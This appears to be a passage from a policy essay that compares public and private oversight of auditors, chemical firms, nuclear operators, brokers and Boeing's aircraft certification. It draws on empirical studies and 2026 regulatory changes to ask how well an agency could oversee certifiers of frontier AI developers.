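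The PCAOB did not reach every auditor at once, which gave the researchers something to compare:

1. In 2003 it carried out limited inspections of the four largest American audit firms.
2. In 2004 it began full yearly inspections of firms with more than 100 clients. Gipper and colleagues compared these firms' clients with foreign companies that traded on American exchanges but had foreign auditors, whom the PCAOB was not yet inspecting.
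3. It worked through the smaller firms over three years, so the researchers could compare clients of firms it had inspected with clients of firms still waiting.

The share-price reaction to earnings news rose by almost 20% for the large audit firms' clients. A surprise that would once have moved a share price by 5% now moved it by nearly 6%. Reactions also rose significantly for the smaller firms' clients, which is especially useful evidence because few other parts of the Act took effect for those companies at the same time.

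The main reason to doubt the finding is that other changes at the time might explain it. The Act also tightened companies' internal controls, and investors might have been regaining confidence after Enron. But the effect was even stronger for companies exempt from an important part of the new rules on internal controls, and it was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, who had the most trust to win back. Two of the three researchers had held positions at the PCAOB, although it did not fund the study.

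The study measures investors' confidence, which can rise without diligence improving. A hospital might likewise trust AI certificates more after a regulator appeared, even if certifiers worked no harder. Gipper and colleagues cite more direct evidence from a large study by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, which found that PCAOB inspections improved audits of companies' internal controls. They did not weigh the benefits against the costs.

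The PCAOB largely replaced peer review but left the auditors in place. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that the PCAOB used the old peer review reports to decide which weaker firms to look at first. Many firms then left the peer review programme. In accounting, public oversight seems to have strengthened the private certifiers while displacing the private body that had checked them. An AI regulator could have the same effect if it took over the job that Brundage and colleagues give to their "auditor of auditors".

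Displacing peer review meant losing the overall verdict that peer reviewers gave each firm, because PCAOB reports do not include one. The PCAOB also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but clients may never learn of them. Hilary and Lennox point out that the PCAOB also gives notice of its inspections, so it cannot easily catch a firm unprepared.

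### A weaker inspector in 2026

In January the SEC (2026) approved a PCAOB budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. The SEC (2026) also appointed three new board members and a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent 40 years at EY, one of the four largest firms the PCAOB inspects. He presumably knows how auditors hide poor work, but his appointment also shows how easily people from an industry can end up leading its overseer.

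At Logothetis's first open meeting as PCAOB chair, the board asked the public how it should change its inspections. He told staff to seek further comments on a delayed quality-control standard, including which parts were unnecessary (Mondaq, *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting*, 2026). In June he outlined plans to revamp the inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, 2026). By late August the PCAOB was preparing to close the office that represents investors' interests (Cohn, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, 2026).

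The PCAOB has since approved a budget of $350 million for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), which would be about 12% less than it had in 2025. That is still 35 times the yearly budget of the American centre that tests AI models. On 10 November, the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five specialised units, including a Super Intelligence Unit (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*).

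These changes do not prove that inspections have become worse. The PCAOB took fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than in 2024, but board members who oversee audits still consider its inspection reports important when judging an auditor, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*. If Gipper and colleagues are right about why investors reacted more strongly, investors should eventually react less if inspections become seriously weaker.

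The changes at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) suggest that the benefits of overseeing AI certifiers may not last. A certifier that expects the regulator to be lenient next year has less reason to be diligent this year. The PCAOB had two decades to hire inspectors and establish habits before these changes, and a new AI agency would start without either.

### Chemical companies without an iron fist

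In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The American industry association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for failing to meet the codes.

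King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. It used the reports of toxic releases that American factories have to file with the Environmental Protection Agency. It weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each of 3,606 factories with others of similar size making similar products.

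Companies that joined the programme were dirtier to begin with, and they improved no faster than the rest. In the main analysis they improved more slowly, but the difference was not statistically significant after King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more honestly. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so an observer who looked only at members would have thought the programme a success.

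In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger followed 3,278 factories from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Because companies chose whether to join, they used the characteristics of a company's other factories to predict membership. This works only if those characteristics affect the factory's pollution solely through membership. The size of the estimate also depends on the method. The estimated increase in pollution relative to a factory's output was 15.1% in the published version but 7% to 9% in several analyses in an earlier draft.

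The same two economists found that Responsible Care reduced accidents by about three a year per 100 factories, or 69%, using their main method, but by only 0.66 using a second method. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, found no significant reduction from 1995 to 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up.

If both early results are right, the programme reduced accidents but failed to reduce pollution. A likely reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own factory and injures its staff, whereas the neighbours breathe most of the fumes. An industry body for AI might do well at preventing outages and embarrassing errors, which drive away customers, but badly at preventing thefts of model weights that mostly harm other people.

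### Adding an outside certifier

In 2005 the association changed the programme to require certification by independent auditors. All members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007 and renew their certificates every three years. This was close to what AI developers are asked to do under the White House accord. Government agencies regulated the factories, but the industry association ran the certification scheme.

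Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with other companies before and after the change, using data from 821 factories from 1996 to 2010, and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 factories over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents.

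Neither result rules out a modest benefit that the data were too noisy to reveal. Membership was voluntary, so members may have differed from other companies in ways the researchers could not fully correct for. Certification also had less left to add because laws covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, according to an earlier draft of the emissions study (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013).

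The most important factor is probably that the auditors confirmed a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals but did not require it to reach any particular level of emissions. A factory could therefore pass and keep polluting, just as a developer could pass an audit under the accord with controls that were weak but worked as intended.

King has said that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later studies suggest that this promise was smaller than it had seemed. King also concludes, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes use pressure from outside groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline their members. Companies certified under Responsible Care faced much less of that threat than nuclear operators did.

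### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO's teams, which include staff from other operators, visit each plant and give it a confidential grade. The operators' chief executives learn how their plants compare, which can embarrass those with the lowest grades. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums, so a bad grade can make a plant's insurance more expensive.

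The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a government agency, has its own inspectors at every plant and can shut a reactor down. King and Lenox report that INPO twice chose to reveal its assessment of a plant to the NRC. The NRC then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

Núñez Errázuriz's game predicts that an SRO will not report its own members, but INPO's position was different because it could tell a regulator about a bad operator without telling buyers. Its members also had much to lose from each other's carelessness, since another accident could have closed reactors across the country. If an operator ignored INPO's private criticism, the NRC could force it to change when INPO could not.

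Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, considers it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His account matches the theory that a threat of intervention can make a private body diligent, but an important difference is that the NRC also inspected plants constantly. INPO kept working even though a public inspector was already there, contrary to what van Koten's model would predict.

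The evidence from nuclear power is much weaker than the evidence from accounting. All US nuclear plant operators belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so nobody can compare members with non-members. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from INPO.

Two sets of inspectors can also miss the same thing. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, despite visits from both INPO and the NRC. A few months before the discovery, the NRC had let the operator put off an inspection by about six weeks.

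### Brokers with two overseers

FINRA, which the SEC oversees, comes closest to the arrangement many people propose for AI. It can fine or expel any of its more than 3,000 member firms and bar individual brokers. The SEC can also inspect and sue brokers directly.

FINRA's record is hard to judge by counting penalties. If FINRA rarely punishes one group, such as the investment bankers who advise on takeovers, that group may be behaving well or FINRA may not be looking for misconduct. Researchers also can't make the kind of comparison Gipper and colleagues made, because no comparable group of American brokers has operated without FINRA or SEC oversight.

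Known frauds show that FINRA and the SEC can both fail to stop the same scheme. Allen Stanford sold about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit through a FINRA member brokerage. FINRA later found in its own review that it had received warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency's examiners had suspected fraud since 1997 and had examined Stanford's business four times, but the SEC did not sue until 2009.

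In this case the examiners did their job, but the agency's lawyers did not act on their findings. According to the inspector general, officials believed that their superiors judged them by the number of cases they brought, which made a long and complicated case unattractive. Public regulators can therefore have the same problem as Bova and colleagues' verifiers, who become idle when the government pays them by the number of violations they catch. An AI agency that counted its completed investigations might pursue ten cases of missing documents instead of investigating one difficult question, such as whether a developer could control its model.

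Nobody can tell from the Stanford case how many frauds FINRA and the SEC prevented, since a fraud that never happens leaves no record. But the case does show that a second overseer is not like a second independent test, because each overseer may assume that the other is dealing with the problem.

### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

Aviation had a powerful public regulator, the FAA, for decades before the Boeing 737 MAX. But the FAA, on which Amodei models his proposed AI agency, authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to do much of the checking of aircraft designs on its behalf, so Boeing was paying many of the people who certified its aircraft.

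The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings set off the software on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

Boeing had made the software more powerful late in the aircraft's development. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA officials who decided how much training airline pilots would need. More training would have made the aircraft less attractive to airlines.

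The employees who worked on the FAA's behalf could lose favour with their employer by being strict, much as an outside certifier can lose a client. A House committee that investigated the crashes reported that, in a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

The FAA also failed to act on a risk it knew about. After the first crash, its own analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

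Few companies had more to lose from a scandal than Boeing, but fear for its reputation did not make it careful enough either. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States, and the scandal cost Boeing many billions of dollars.

The Boeing case shows that a legal power to inspect is not enough. The FAA could have examined the software more closely, but its officials did not know how much it had changed, and the people who knew worked for Boeing. One disaster cannot show that delegation usually fails, especially one that people study because it went so badly. US airlines went almost 16 years from February 2009 without a major fatal crash, and the FAA relied heavily on manufacturers' employees throughout.

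AI developers have a similar advantage over any agency. The accord's auditors are at least outsiders, but the internal teams that will check the companies' monitoring first are closer to Boeing's certifiers. An outside auditor that mostly rereads those teams' work could miss whatever they leave out.

### Which industry is most like frontier AI?

No industry matches frontier AI closely. The table compares them on the features that probably affect how well public oversight works.

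| Industry | Companies under scrutiny | How failures come to light | Who suffers most | Can the regulator look for itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | About 1,000 audit firms | Corrected accounts and company collapses, sometimes years later | Investors | Yes, since 2003 |
| Chemicals | About 1,500 | Yearly emissions reports; accidents | Workers and neighbours | Yes, at factories |
| Nuclear power | A few dozen at most | Frequent small faults; almost no major accidents | Neighbours and other operators | Yes, with inspectors at each plant |
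| Brokerage | More than 3,000 | Customer complaints; large frauds can stay hidden for years | Customers | Yes |
| Airliners | One large American maker | Rare crashes that nobody can miss | Passengers | Yes, but it relies on the maker's staff |
| Frontier AI | About six | Frequent errors; thefts and skipped tests can stay hidden | Customers and strangers | Yes in the EU; mostly by consent in the United States |

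Nuclear power is the most encouraging comparison. It has few operators, and an accident at one could hurt them all. But King and Lenox note that government regulation had reduced competition in the nuclear industry. The operators could share safety methods without losing customers to each other. A frontier developer that explains how it controls a new model may also reveal how it built the model, and one that delays a release for safety may lose sales to a rival.

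Aviation is more like AI in this respect. Boeing was racing Airbus, its only large rival, and wanted to avoid anything that would delay the MAX or make it harder to sell. The regulator also depended on Boeing for much of its technical knowledge. Even so, aviation authorities eventually grounded the aircraft because crashes are so visible. By contrast, if poor security let thieves copy a model's weights, officials might not learn of it for years, and they could not take the copy out of use.

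With only six AI developers to inspect, an agency could keep staff at all of them, as the NRC does at reactors. The PCAOB, by contrast, has to choose a few audits from the thousands that each large firm carries out. The small number of developers would also make expulsion, the strongest punishment, hard to use. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without much effect on anyone else, but shutting out one of six AI developers would disrupt every hospital that used its models.

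Auditing provides the best evidence that public inspection can improve on private certification, but it was also the easiest industry in which to measure the effect. Gipper and colleagues had data on thousands of earnings announcements, and the inspector began inspecting different firms at different times. Six AI developers would be too few for such a study, and a regulator would probably start inspecting all of them at once.

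It could still copy part of the design by randomly choosing which of a developer's certified controls to examine each quarter, then checking whether certifiers did better work on the controls it had told them it might inspect. That would at least measure whether the prospect of a public inspection changes a certifier's behaviour. To learn whether developers became more careful, researchers would need something like the chemical industry's emissions reports. Every developer, certified or not, would have to publish figures on security lapses, skipped tests and unauthorised access in the same form.
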